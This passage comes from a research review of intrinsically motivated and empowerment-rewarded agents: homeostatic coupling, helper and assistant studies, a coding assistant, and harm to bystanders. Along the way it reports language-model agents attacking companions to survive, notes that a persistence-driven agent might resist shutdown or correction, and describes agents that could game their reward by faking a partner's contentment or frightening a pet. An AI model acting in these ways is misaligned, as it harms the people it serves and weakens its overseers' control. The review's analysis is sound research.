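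A proper test could use Harvest. One agent would have only an intrinsic reward, such as curiosity, empowerment or path entropy. The others would be ordinary apple pickers with fixed policies, so that they couldn't adapt to protect themselves. For each picker $b$, the harm would be

$$\text{harm}_b = \mathbb{E}[R_b \mid \text{agent stands still}] - \mathbb{E}[R_b \mid \text{agent follows its intrinsic reward}],$$

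where $R_b$ is the points that the picker earns. Researchers could do the same with the pickers' empowerment to see whether the agent traps or removes them without taking their apples.

An intrinsically motivated agent should be compared with more than an agent that stands still. In Harvest, an agent collects an apple by stepping on it, so even one with no interest in apples will destroy some as it walks around. An agent that moves at random would show how much harm comes from just moving around, and one trained to collect apples would show how much comes from pursuing them. The intrinsically motivated agent would have to do less harm than the random one before its objective could be credited with protecting the pickers.

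It isn't obvious what would happen. A curious agent might leave the last apples in a patch alone, because a bare patch never changes and soon becomes boring. It might also shoot the pickers to see how they react. An empowerment maximiser would have a reason to remove the pickers with the beam if their movements interfered with its own, but a reason to keep them around if it could steer them. Changing how targets react to the beam would help to distinguish these motives. If a curious agent shoots the pickers when they react in interesting ways but leaves them alone when they don't react, it spared them only because shooting them was uninteresting.

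## Experiments that link one agent's objective to another's state

In Cleanup and Harvest, agents are rewarded for collecting apples in addition to any intrinsic reward, so it is hard to tell why they help each other. Some researchers have run simpler experiments in which one agent has food and another needs it. They vary whether the agent with food can see the other's need and whether that need affects its own reward. These experiments most directly test whether a self-interested agent will help once it knows that another needs help.

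### Agents that keep themselves in balance

Most of these experiments use homeostatic agents. Homeostasis is the process by which a living body keeps variables such as temperature near the values it needs to survive. A homeostatic agent has an internal variable, usually energy, and a target value for it called the set point. Its drive $D$ measures how far it is from the set point, and it earns reward by reducing that drive:

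$$r_{t+1} = k\,(D_t - D_{t+1}),$$

where $k$ sets the scale. In one of the tasks below, the drive is the square of the distance from the set point, and a meal adds 0.1 units of energy. A meal that takes a hungry agent from 0.4 units below the set point to 0.3 below reduces the drive from 0.16 to 0.09, so it earns $0.07k$. For an agent only 0.1 below, the same meal earns $0.01k$, and eating beyond the set point loses reward.

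Homeostasis differs from empowerment and curiosity because the designer chooses which variable the agent must keep in balance. But it is just as self-directed, since its formula refers only to the agent's own body.

### Seeing a need and being coupled to it

Capuchin monkeys sometimes share food through a mesh with a neighbour that has none. Yoshida and Man (2024), in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, turned this into a task for two agents, the Possessor and the Partner. Each has either high or low energy. At every step, an agent with high energy has a 10% chance of dropping to low, where it stays until it eats. The Possessor can either eat, which restores its own energy, or pass food, which restores the Partner's. The Partner can only wait. A run ends after 2,000 steps, or earlier if either agent stays low for ten steps in a row.

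Yoshida and Man trained the Possessor under four conditions. In the first, it knew only its own energy and had a drive based on that alone. In the second, it could also see the Partner's energy. In the third, it couldn't see the Partner's energy, but its drive included the Partner's:

$$D = D_{\text{possessor}} + 0.5\,D_{\text{partner}}.$$

In the fourth, it had both the information and the coupling.

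Without coupling, the Possessor rarely passed food and the runs stayed short, whether or not it could see the Partner's energy. With coupling, it kept both agents healthy. If it could see the Partner's energy, it passed food mainly when that energy was low; otherwise, it passed food often as a precaution.

The numbers in the fuller study, Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, make it possible to check why. An agent's drive is 0.05 when its energy is high and 3.00 when it is low. Suppose the Possessor is high and the Partner is low. These are the Possessor's expected drives after one step:

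| Possessor's drive | If it eats | If it passes food |
|---|---|---|
| Own energy only | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| Coupled to the Partner | 1.55 | 0.37 |

For an uncoupled Possessor, passing food only adds a risk of going hungry. Eating is its best choice in every situation, so information about the Partner can't improve its decisions. The rules of the task therefore explain why seeing the Partner's state doesn't lead to sharing, and training confirms only that the learning algorithm found the best policy. Yoshida and Man conclude in the first study that agents need a motive beyond their own homeostasis to behave prosocially. Their conclusion holds for this task but isn't a general result, because the Partner can never do anything in return.

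Two further tasks make helping less of a sacrifice or potentially useful to the helper. In one, a corridor of five cells, the Partner can't leave the left end and the food is at the right end. The Possessor has to fetch the food, carry it across and hand it over. Each agent uses 0.003 units of energy per step, so one meal lasts about 33 steps, and the Possessor has ample time to feed both. Without coupling, it still didn't feed the Partner, which would have brought it no benefit.

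In the last task, both agents roam an open field and either can help the other. An agent whose energy falls below −0.7 can't move and depends on its companion for food. Random accidents also leave an agent immobile, with about 300 steps to live. Coupled agents learned to bring food to an immobile companion, but uncoupled agents didn't, even though they might later have needed the same help themselves.

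### Reading need from outward signs

In these tasks, the program gives the Possessor the Partner's exact energy level. Real agents have to infer another agent's internal state from its behaviour. In the 2025 study, each agent therefore displays an "expression", a list of five numbers that a fixed neural network computes from its energy. The Possessor knows its own energy, so it can learn a decoder that estimates energy from its own expressions. It then applies this decoder to the Partner's expressions and adds the estimated drive to its own.

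Yoshida and Man compared trained decoders with random, untrained ones in the corridor. The table gives the average number of steps that both agents survived. Where there are two figures, one is for a Possessor that saw the raw expression and the other is for a Possessor that saw the decoded energy.

| Possessor | Trained decoder | Untrained decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Sees the Partner's signs, no coupling | 356 / 342 | 368 / 295 |
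| Coupled, doesn't see the signs separately | 2,147 | 1,628 |
| Coupled and sees the signs | 2,625 / 2,812 | 1,125 / 1,182 |

A Partner that starts at the set point and never eats lasts 333 steps, so the uncoupled Possessors' results are about what we would expect if they gave it no food. Training the decoder clearly helped the Possessors that also saw the signs. For Possessors that didn't see them, the results varied so much between runs that the advantage is uncertain.

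Even an untrained decoder kept the Partner alive much longer than no coupling did. Yoshida and Man didn't expect this and call for more experiments. An untrained decoder's output may still change with the Partner's energy, which would give the Possessor a crude incentive to feed the Partner.

The method depends on both agents having exactly the same link between energy and expression. Yoshida and Man justify this by the similarity of animals within a species, but a robot and a person are not similar in this way. A robot that learned to recognize hunger from its own motors could not be expected to read a human face correctly.

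Tying an agent's reward to its partner's outward signs also creates a new way to fail. The Possessor's reward depends on how distressed the Partner appears. In these tasks, the Possessor can change that only by feeding the Partner, but an agent that could make its partner look content without feeding it would earn the same reward.

### Cutting the link

Sanyal (2026), in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, repeated the comparison with an agent simple enough to inspect completely. The agent doesn't learn. It has a small hand-built controller whose past states feed into its later ones. It simulates possible sequences of actions and chooses the one that leads to the best predicted internal state. Its distress is

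$$d = d_{\text{self}} + \lambda\, d_{\text{other}},$$

where each $d$ on the right is an agent's shortfall from the set point and $\lambda$ is the strength of the coupling.

In the one-step task, the agent has one item of food and 0.55 units of energy, and its partner has 0.20. An exact calculation shows that the agent switches from eating the food to passing it to its partner when $\lambda$ reaches about 0.91. Without coupling, the agent ends with 0.79 and the partner with 0.19. With $\lambda = 0.95$, the agent ends with 0.54 and the partner with 0.44. This meets the test for helping at a sacrifice because the agent gives up energy it could have kept.

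The rescue task is set in a corridor with food at one end, the partner at the other and a hazard in the middle. An uncoupled agent fetches the food and eats it, even if it has access to the partner's energy level. A coupled agent carries the food across and hands it over at step 9. The partner ends with 0.27 units instead of 0.02, and the agent with 0.605 instead of 0.745. The agent plans ten steps ahead, so one with the same coupling but a slightly shorter horizon would probably not attempt the rescue.

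Sanyal then deliberately disrupted the coupling. Turning it off stopped the helping in both tasks, as did giving it a wrong value for the partner's energy. A sham lesion, which left the coupling intact, had no effect. Since the planner and the available actions stayed the same throughout, the coupling must have caused the helping.

Coupling still didn't guarantee a rescue. Agents that used little energy helped at a coupling strength of 0.25, but no strength up to 1 produced a rescue when they used more.

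Sanyal interprets the negative result cautiously. When $\lambda$ is zero, the partner's energy doesn't affect the agent's score, so seeing it couldn't have made a difference. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out that observation could lead a more complex agent to help.

One of the four terms in the score of Sanyal's agent is the coupled distress, so the partner's distress directly lowers the score. This weakens Sanyal's argument that the coupling is also more than a relabeled social reward because the partner's welfare enters the agent's internal state and not its objective. Sanyal's agent helps because its designer made its score depend on another's condition, which is much the same reason that the altruistic pendulum helps in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*.

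### When only one side cares

The partners in these food tasks can't exploit the help they receive. Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, tested a similar link in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where they can. Two cooperators earn 3 points each and two defectors 1 each. A defector facing a cooperator earns 5, and the cooperator earns nothing. Each agent predicts its partner's next move and then values an action at

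$$(1-\mu)\times\text{own points} + \mu\times\text{partner's points}.$$

In a single round, if the partner cooperates, cooperating is worth 3 and defecting is worth $5(1-\mu)$, so cooperating is better when $\mu$ is above 0.4. If the partner defects, cooperating is better when $\mu$ is above 0.2. An agent with a weight above 0.4 therefore cooperates whatever its partner does.

Albarracin and colleagues found lasting cooperation when both agents gave each other's points enough weight, but when only one did, the other exploited it. Predicting the partner didn't produce cooperation when $\mu$ was zero. Learning more about the partner helped a little near the boundary between cooperating and defecting. Planning further ahead strongly increased cooperation with a partner that repaid it, such as one that copies the agent's last move.

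The formula can also represent spite, because an agent with a negative weight on its partner's points gains when the partner loses points. In all these experiments, the researchers chose the sign and strength of the link between agents. The food tasks also have only two agents, so they can't show whether an agent coupled to one partner would take food from a third agent to feed that partner.

### The pet and the cat

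Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues put an agent and a pet on a 5-by-5 grid with a fence. The agent's objective has no term for the pet's welfare, but the agent opens the fence for the pet when $\beta$, the objective's weight on unpredictability, is high enough. The agent's moves always work as intended, so all the unpredictability comes from the pet, which picks at random among the moves open to it.

With $\beta = 0$, the agent gets no reward for the pet's movements, and pulling the lever is only one more available action in the lever's corner. Raising $\beta$ gives the agent a reason to open the fence, because a pet with more room is harder to predict. The pet has nine possible next positions in the middle of the open grid ($\log_2 9 = 3.17$ bits) and at most six behind the closed fence (2.58 bits). Opening the fence adds about 0.4 bits per step, averaged over a long random walk.

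The agent gives up some of its own action entropy, but much less than that. In the lever's corner, it can stay put, move to any of three other cells or pull the lever. Leaving the lever alone reduces its choices from five to four, a loss of at most 0.32 bits, and only on the steps it spends there.

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues put "altruistic" in quotation marks when they describe this result. They measure the pet's freedom by its state entropy, a measure that would also reward the agent for frightening the pet. Suppose a contented pet stays where it is nine times in ten and otherwise moves at random to one of the eight cells around it. The entropy of its next position is then 0.77 bits. If the pet panics and runs about at random, that entropy can be as high as 3.17 bits. An agent that could frighten the pet would gain far more by doing so than by opening the fence.

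The agent would also open the fence for a pet that felt safer with it closed, because its objective rewards the pet's unpredictability whether or not the pet gets what it wants.

The weight $\beta$, which drew an agent into the noisy room, had a similar effect on a simulated cart balancing a pole. The cart's actions sometimes failed in one half of its track. Raising $\beta$ made the cart spend more time in that half, which in some settings considerably reduced how long it survived. In the journal version of the paper, Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues call a preference for uncertain outcomes "risk sensitivity", a term that describes the pet's owner better than "altruism" does.

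In another of their simulations, the agent is a mouse that needs food from a corner of its world, and a cat tends to move towards the mouse and kills it on contact. The mouse often teases the cat, then leads it around an obstacle and reaches the food while the cat is still following. Because $\beta$ is zero, the mouse values only variety in its own future actions, which being killed would end.

The mouse's state includes the cat's location, just as the other agent's state includes the pet's, so including another animal's location isn't enough to make an agent treat that animal well. The pet benefits because its movements add to the score, while the cat's movements matter to the mouse only as a danger to avoid or redirect. Luring the cat away does it no measurable harm because the simulated cat never gets hungry, but a cat that had to eat would be worse off.

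### Whether vulnerability leads to care

In all the successful experiments, a designer linked one agent's objective to another's state. Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, argue that care can also arise from having a body. A body can be irreversibly damaged, so an agent that wants to persist has to preserve its long-term options. Other agents can increase or reduce those options, and when nobody fully controls the world, cooperation often leaves more options than fighting does. The agent may also come to treat whatever it can reliably coordinate with, including other agents, as part of itself, and so protect their options along with its own.

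They present no new experiment, and neither of the two results they cite on care supports the idea that vulnerability leads to it. Yoshida and Man's uncoupled agents could also run out of energy and die, but they didn't help. The difference was the coupling, which Yoshida and Man added by hand. The agent with the pet has no energy to lose and can't die, so mortality can't explain its behaviour.

If an agent expands its self to include others because they are reliable and easy to coordinate with, it has the most reason to protect those who do what it expects. The empowerment maximiser similarly valued B as an obedient operator of its switch. Such an agent would have little reason to include someone who is ill, confused or unwilling to cooperate, though that person may need care most.

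Yoshida and Man's field task doesn't refute Christov-Moore and colleagues' argument, however, because the argument is about agents that plan over long horizons, and the agents in the task were short-sighted. Each had an accident about once in 2,000 steps on average, while a discount of 0.99 per step leaves a reward 500 steps away with less than 1% of its value. The chance that a companion might later help in return was therefore worth almost nothing. A better test would give uncoupled agents a longer horizon and more frequent accidents. If they then helped each other, researchers could make one of them immune to accidents and see whether it continued to help. If it stopped, it had helped only because it might need help itself.

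Christov-Moore and colleagues leave the comparison of competitive and cooperative settings to future work. They concede that an agent motivated to persist might resist being switched off or corrected, but reply that vulnerable agents may be easier to correct because they share priorities with people. However, shared priorities can also cause conflict, as when two agents need the same food.

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed pairs of language-model agents in an environment without food. Each agent started with 20 units of energy, lost at least one per step and died at zero. It could share its energy or kill the other agent and take its energy. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 50%. Claude 3.5 Haiku never attacked and shared in 83.3% of trials, while GPT-4.1 neither attacked nor shared. When the prompt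 described the situation as a game, GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 16.7%.

These are older models, and the percentages are consistent with only six trials each. The models also had no reward for staying alive, so they are not homeostatic agents. But they all faced the same risk of death and still differed greatly in how they treated their companions. That difference must have come from something other than vulnerability, most likely from how the companies trained them.

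## Experiments with assistants rewarded for a person's options

The coupled agents in the food tasks helped because a designer had specified what their partners needed. An assistant for people rarely has that information. If it infers a person's goal from their behaviour, it may infer the wrong goal and help with that instead. An assistant rewarded for the person's empowerment doesn't need to infer their goal.

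*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the difference with a robot that controls four doors. The person wants to go through door C. A robot that infers goals guesses B and opens only that door. A robot that measures the person's empowerment opens both B and C. It has no reason to open A, which is too small for the person, or D, which leads to the same place as C.

### Companions that protect the player

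In 2016, Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton, in *Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation*, applied this idea to characters that accompany the player of a video game. Designers usually script such companions by hand, and the scripts break when the game changes. This companion instead takes the action with the highest expected value of

$$0.5\,\mathfrak{E}_{\text{player}} + 0.2\,\mathfrak{E}_{\text{companion}} + 0.3\,\mathfrak{E}_{\text{transfer}}.$$

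Transfer empowerment here is the information the companion's actions could carry into what the player later senses. It keeps the companion close enough to be useful. For example, the companion follows the player down a narrow corridor, although it has fewer options there than in the middle of a room.

The companion also shoots an enemy that is about to shoot the player, even if the enemy is no threat to the companion. If enemies threaten both of them, the companion dodges first and rescues the player afterwards if the player would only be wounded, but sacrifices itself if the player would die.

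The companion sacrifices itself because of how its objective is weighted. A dead companion can't influence the player, and a dead player can't sense anything, so the transfer term is zero if either one dies. The companion then compares half of the player's empowerment with a fifth of its own, so it should sacrifice itself whenever the player's empowerment is more than 40% of its own. The companion does give something up to help the player, but the designers determined how much when they chose the weights by trial and error. Their only evidence is descriptions and videos of a few scenes, and they did not run a study with players.

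### The same formula with a minus sign

*New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean* (Guckelsberger, Salge and Togelius, 2018) kept the formula but gave the player's empowerment a negative weight. The resulting opponent pushed the player off a platform surrounded by lava and blocked every way back.

The researchers then gave the opponent the ability to heal the player. It still pushed the player into the lava, but when the player was close to death, it healed them just enough to keep them alive, leaving them too weak to get back to the platform. The opponent can influence a living player, so healing kept its own empowerment up while the player's stayed low. With less weight on its own empowerment, the opponent let the player die.

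| Weight on the player's empowerment | Weight on the character's own | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | Protects the player and will die for them |
| 0 | Any | Ignores threats to the player |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | Pushes the player into lava and keeps them barely alive |

The two studies also use different weights on the character's own empowerment and on transfer, so the change of sign isn't the only difference between them. But the transfer weight is positive in both, because influence over the player is as useful for harming them as for helping them. An observer who saw only the healing might call the opponent kind. The companion's helpfulness therefore comes from the positive weight on the player's empowerment rather than from empowerment itself. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* makes the same point about its own method, warning that changing the sign is trivial and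 that someone could use the result to handicap political opponents.

### A copilot for a lunar lander

Du and colleagues were the first to test the idea with real users, but they began with a simulated person on a grid. The person is trapped by heavy blocks and is trying to reach a goal. The assistant can move the blocks but can't see the goal. The table gives the share of 100 trials in which the person reached the goal and, in brackets, the average number of steps in those successful trials.

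| Assistant | Person trapped in a corner | Person trapped in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, one of them right | 100% (4.35) | 100% (2.57) |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 92% (4.51) | 55% (3.3) |
| Infers the goal, with every cell a candidate | 90% (4.35) | 50% (2.27) |
| Maximises empowerment | 100% (5.24) | 100% (4.8) |

Goal inference is faster than rewarding the assistant for the person's options, and just as reliable, when the assistant has a short list of possible goals that includes the right one. Without such a list, the assistant sometimes puts a block on top of the goal. The person then waits beside the block, which gives the assistant no new information, and neither of them does anything useful after that.

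Calculating empowerment was too slow for a study with people, so Du and colleagues used a rough substitute that is easy to compute. The program simulates ten random sequences of actions and measures the variance of where they end. Variance measures how far apart the outcomes are, not how many there are. Suppose one person in a corridor can reach only its two ends, ten cells apart, while another can reach all 11 cells. If each reachable cell is equally likely, the variance is 25 for the first person and 10 for the second, but the first has 1 bit of empowerment and the second has 3.46.

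The study used *Lunar Lander*, a difficult game in which the player must land a spacecraft between two flags. A copilot program can override the player's controls. It has a record of the player's last 20 actions but no data on where the flags are. Twenty people played 50 rounds with each of two copilots, in varied order and without knowing how they differed. One copilot learned from the game's reward alone, and the other also received the variance bonus. The bonus raised the rate of successful landings from 17% to 33% (p < 0.0001).

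This is good evidence that the bonus helped people land, but weaker evidence that it gave them control. On a seven-point scale, people rated their control over the lander at 4.7 with the bonus and 3.6 without it, but the difference was not significant after a correction for the number of questions (p = 0.175). The bonus also depends on where random controls would take the craft, so it measures how controllable the craft is, not how much of that control the player has. With the bonus, the copilot learned to keep the craft slow and stable, which players generally found useful even though it left them with less control over the side thrusters.

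### Counting another agent's choices

AvE needs a simulator of the world to try out actions in. Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, wanted an assistant that could learn from observation alone. They call the agent it serves the leader and propose three measures of the leader's choice:

- Discrete choice is the number of different states the leader could be in after $n$ steps.
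- Entropic choice is the entropy of that future state.
- Immediate choice is the entropy of the leader's next action.

All three use the leader's actual policy, which makes them closer to effective empowerment than to empowerment. Entropic choice equals effective empowerment if the world is deterministic. Otherwise, it also counts the world's noise, as path entropy can, so a leader blown about by the wind would seem to have plenty of choice.

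The researchers trained the leader first, froze its policy and then trained an assistant to maximise the leader's choice. For comparison, they trained another assistant on the leader's reward, which a real assistant wouldn't have access to.

In a foraging game, a leader and an assistant have to stand on different sides of an apple to collect it. An assistant that maximised immediate choice eventually helped the leader about as well as one that received the leader's reward. In another task, the assistant hands out three kinds of resource to two consumers, each of which wants only two of the kinds. The consumers failed to get what they wanted 33.6% of the time with random handouts, 8.1% with an assistant trained on their rewards and 7.9% with one that maximised immediate choice.

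In a game of tag, three assistants protect a leader from three pursuers. Training the assistants to maximise the leader's immediate choice worked better than having them share the leader's reward, and they learned to intercept the pursuers. Franzmeyer and colleagues suspect this is because immediate choice changes at every step, while the leader's reward changes mainly when a pursuer catches it. If so, the choice measure was easier to learn from, but not necessarily a better description of what the leader wanted. The assistants also received a small penalty for leaving the playing area.

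In the foraging and tag games, the program used the leader's policy directly to calculate how much choice the leader had, so those results don't show that an assistant can estimate this by watching the leader.

Oddly, an assistant that maximises immediate choice scores higher when the leader is undecided than when the leader is certain what to do. A leader that is indifferent between five actions has 2.32 bits of immediate choice, while one that takes a single action 90% of the time and splits the rest evenly among the other four has only 0.67 bits. In these games, leaders had more choice when they were doing well, because they could approach several apples or escape in several directions. But a person who is hesitating because they are confused would also score highly.

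### Learning the estimate from experience

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* replaced simulated sequences of actions with a learned estimate of effective empowerment. The assistant learns two predictors of where things will be later. One knows the person's current action $a^H$ and the other doesn't. Both know the current state $s$ and the assistant's own action $a^R$. The reward compares their predictions for a future state $s^+$:

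$$r = \log_2\frac{P(s^+ \mid s, a^R, a^H)}{P(s^+ \mid s, a^R)}.$$

Suppose the predictors estimate a 10% chance that a person will later be in the kitchen, and a 40% chance given that the person has turned left. If the person turns left and ends up there, the assistant receives a reward of $\log_2(0.4/0.1) = 2$ bits. If a locked door makes the person end up in the same place whichever way they turn, the reward is zero. The predictors learn to distinguish the real future of a moment from futures that belong to other moments. This technique, called contrastive learning, also works on images.

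The researchers repeated AvE's block task with more blocks. With two blocks, the methods performed about equally, but with five or more, AvE did worse than an assistant that moved at random. They then used *Overcooked*, a game in which two cooks prepare dishes together. Here the "person" was a program trained to imitate another player's behaviour. The table shows average scores in three kitchens.

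| Assistant | Asymmetric kitchen | Ring-shaped kitchen | Cramped kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned effective empowerment | 72.0 | 8.4 | 91.3 |
| Infers the person's reward | 60.3 | 6.0 | 39.2 |
| AvE | 36.7 | 5.7 | 5.1 |
| Moves at random | 59.4 | 6.0 | 69.3 |

The new method is clearly a better choice than AvE for tasks of this size, but the random assistant is the more informative comparison, and the new method beats it by only 21% to 40%. The paper doesn't test the method with real people. The assistant has to see the person's actions, and it learns by trial and error, which could be unpleasant for anyone it practised on. If it can limit what it observes, it may find a way to raise its score without helping.

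### A coding assistant that stops at decisions

Ellis, Myers and colleagues applied the idea to language models in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025), which later appeared at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. They start from a common complaint about coding assistants. An assistant writes a large block of code, and the programmer accepts it, then has to find and fix the one part that rests on a wrong assumption. Their assistant is meant to write the obvious code and stop when the programmer has a decision to make.

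To train it, they take a finished program and cut it at a random point. A language model reads the code before the cut, but not the problem that the program is meant to solve, and calculates how likely the following text is. The method keeps the longest stretch that is still predictable enough:

$$i^* = \max\big\{\,i : -\log_2 \hat\pi(\ell_{n+1:n+i} \mid \ell_{1:n}) < \eta\,\big\}.$$

Here $\ell_{1:n}$ is the code before the cut, $\ell_{n+1:n+i}$ is the next $i$ tokens (words or pieces of words), $\hat\pi$ is the language model's probability for them and $\eta$ is a threshold. With $\eta = 0.32$, the next $i$ tokens must have a combined probability of at least about 80%. If the next four tokens have probabilities of 99%, 95%, 90% and 60%, the first three have a combined probability of 85% and adding the fourth lowers it to 51%, so the method keeps three. The researchers then fine-tune the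 assistant to write such stretches, so it learns to stop where the text becomes hard to predict.

The link to empowerment is an inequality. The effective empowerment of someone typing the next token is the information that this token carries into the finished program, and it can't exceed the entropy of the token:

$$I(\ell_{n+1};\ell^+ \mid \ell_{1:n}) \le H(\ell_{n+1} \mid \ell_{1:n}),$$

where $\ell^+$ is the future text. If the next token is nearly certain, the programmer has almost no influence by typing it and loses little if the assistant does. But the inequality doesn't work in reverse. The name of a variable may be hard to predict and make no difference to what the program does. The method therefore detects predictable text, and it treats unpredictable text as important without checking that it is. It also involves no reward for empowerment during training, because the assistant only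 learns to imitate the selected text.

The method is designed for text written by people, but in these experiments a language model, Gemma 3 27B, wrote all 4,138 training solutions, and the researchers didn't remove the incorrect ones. Gemma also played the programmer in the main simulated test, which used 554 competitive programming problems. The simulated programmer's success rate was on average 192% higher with the new method than with an assistant fine-tuned on the same solutions without the threshold. Both assistants had the advantage of being trained on their user's own code. The method also beat the other assistants when Llama 3.3 70B played the programmer. The ICML version of *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* leaves the 192% out of its abstract and relies on a study with people.

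### What 18 programmers can show

In that study, 18 people each worked on one of two Python problems, spending 25 minutes without help and then 15 minutes with each of two assistants, in random order. Both assistants were versions of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, and suggested code as people typed. One had the new training, while the other had no extra training and its suggestions stopped after 20 tokens. Neither the participants nor the researchers knew which assistant was which.

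| Measure | Trained to empower | Untrained, 20-token limit |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen as more enjoyable to use | 78% | 22% |
| Chosen as more relevant | 61% | 39% |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

The 78% is 14 people out of 18. If people had no preference, at least 14 would choose the new assistant 1.5% of the time, which is the reported p = 0.015. This counts only results in favour of the new assistant, and including equally lopsided results in the other direction gives p = 0.03. The 95% confidence interval runs from 52% to 94%, so the study suggests that most such programmers would prefer the new assistant but gives little information about the size of the majority. The difference in relevance could easily be due to chance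 (p = 0.24).

The new assistant's acceptance rate is 31% higher in relative terms, or about two more accepted suggestions per hundred. The reported p-value of 0.0002 is about what a test would give if it treated all of the roughly 9,700 suggestions as independent. Suggestions shown to the same person aren't independent, because some people accept far more than others, so the evidence is probably weaker than the p-value suggests. People also saw fewer suggestions from the new assistant and accepted fewer in total, about 17 per person compared with 21.

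Ellis and colleagues also emphasise that people deleted 26% less text per accepted suggestion with the new assistant. But its suggestions were about half as long as the other assistant's. If accepted suggestions were of average length, people deleted a larger share of the new assistant's text, about 22% compared with 16%.

The length of the suggestions also makes the main result harder to interpret. People may have liked the new assistant because it stopped at decisions, or because it wrote less and interrupted less often. Testing a third assistant, with suggestions of the same average length but cut at random points, would separate these explanations. The threshold in the user study was also much looser than in the simulations. At $\eta = 4$, a stretch needs a probability of only about 6%, so the assistant could go beyond obvious text and write, for example, ten tokens in a row with a probability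 of 76% each.

A larger study would give a more precise answer. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, had 201 people judge a differently trained assistant and found that satisfaction rose by 17.6% and the time people spent fell by 10.4%. With 201 people, a 78% preference would have a confidence interval of roughly 72% to 84%.

Even a precisely measured preference for an assistant wouldn't show that it empowered people, since people may like an assistant that weakens them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with the AI model Claude for signs that a conversation might distort someone's view of reality, distort their value judgments or lead them to act against their values. This idea of disempowerment is broader than a loss of empowerment measured in bits. Users gave higher approval ratings to conversations with more potential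 for disempowerment.

The coding study's reported results cover preferences and editing, but not whether people solved the problem, understood their program afterwards or could change it when the requirements changed. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) tests some of this more directly, though with simulated users. In one of its tests, a student asks for guidance but not the answer, and an assistant scores well if it helps the student work the problem out.

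### When more options don't help the person

An assistant needs a model of the person to estimate their options, and that model can be wrong. The game companion treated all the player's possible actions as equally likely, including shooting the companion, so it sometimes fled from the player it was supposed to help. Guckelsberger and colleagues fixed this with a rule that made the companion disregard player actions likely to kill it.

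The coding assistant's model predicts what programmers usually write. Suppose nine in ten programmers would sort a list in ascending order. At the 80% threshold, the assistant treats this as obvious and writes it. For the tenth programmer, it has made a decision it was supposed to leave to them, and they can reject the suggestion only if they notice. People with unusual goals are therefore likely to benefit least from an assistant that never asks what they want.

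Short horizons cause a different failure. The companion looked two steps ahead, so at first it didn't protect a player who had enough health to survive those two steps. The researchers fixed this by making a wounded character's actions fail more often, so that each injury reduced the player's empowerment at once.

Franzmeyer and colleagues found a case in which an assistant obstructed the leader. The leader's apple was at the end of a dead-end corridor, where the leader would have few choices. With a short horizon and a high weight on later rewards, the assistant blocked the entrance. With a longer horizon, it stayed out of the way. The researchers also tested AvE at horizons from 1 to 12 steps, in this task and in one where the assistant had to hold a door open. The AvE assistant left the corridor clear only at horizons of 1 and 2 and held the door open only at horizons of 2 to 5, so only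 a horizon of 2 worked in both tasks.

A longer horizon doesn't help if the person wants something that leaves them with fewer options. For example, a lander that could reach many places from the air can go nowhere once it lands. When Du and colleagues gave the bonus too much weight, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, as a commenter on Cannell's proposal had objected. They tried weights from 0.00001 to 10 in tests with simulated pilots, and 0.001 worked best. The copilot in the user study therefore relied on the game's reward for landing to give it the goal.

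*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* gives the example of a couple who have a child. They can go to fewer places on holiday, but nobody wants an assistant that stops people from having children. The example illustrates what Ruiz-Serra and colleagues proved, that influence and goal attainment don't always go together. Heitzig and Potham's alternative, which is based on goal attainment, hasn't yet been tested with people in studies like those on landing and coding.

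Du and colleagues suggest combining empowerment with goal inference. An assistant could help with a specific goal when it is confident and widen the person's options when it isn't. In their grid, this would free the person stuck beside a blocked goal, because moving the block away raises that person's empowerment. But the assistant would have to judge when its guess about the person's goal was good enough to act on, and in the grid it placed the block there because it was confident in a wrong guess.

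## Measured effects of assistants on bystanders

An assistant that moves a block to free one person may put it in a spot that someone else needs. The experiments with companions, copilots and coding assistants couldn't detect this kind of harm because they measured benefits only to the people the assistant served.

In *When Empowerment Disempowers*, Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) added a bystander to simulated grids containing a user and an assistant. The assistant is rewarded only for what happens to the user. The user and the bystander each earn a reward for reaching a goal. Their rewards are independent, and if they have the same goal, both can stand on it at once. Any conflict between them therefore comes from the layout and the assistant's actions, not the payoffs.

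### What counts as disempowering a bystander

Let $J_B(\pi)$ be the bystander's expected total empowerment when the assistant follows policy $\pi$. The assistant disempowers the bystander if

$$J_B(\pi_{\text{assistant}}) < J_B(\pi_{\text{random}}),$$

where the reference is an assistant that picks its actions at random.

A random assistant is a debatable reference because it also blocks corridors and moves boxes, and sometimes freezes the bystander if it can. Suppose that one of its 20 actions freezes the bystander for four steps. The bystander then spends about 19% of the time frozen, so an assistant that never freezes anyone starts with an advantage. Its behaviour might still count as harmful when compared with an assistant that stands still.

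*When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, a later version of the study with Zhang as an additional author, proves a theorem about when disempowerment must occur. In words, if the assistant often faces situations where helping the user hurts the bystander, and the bystander's possible gains in all other situations are bounded, the bystander ends up worse off overall. A simplified version of the reasoning uses three numbers. Let $f$ be the fraction of situations with a harmful trade-off, $\ell$ the least the bystander loses in them and $g$ the most the bystander can gain elsewhere. The bystander loses on balance whenever

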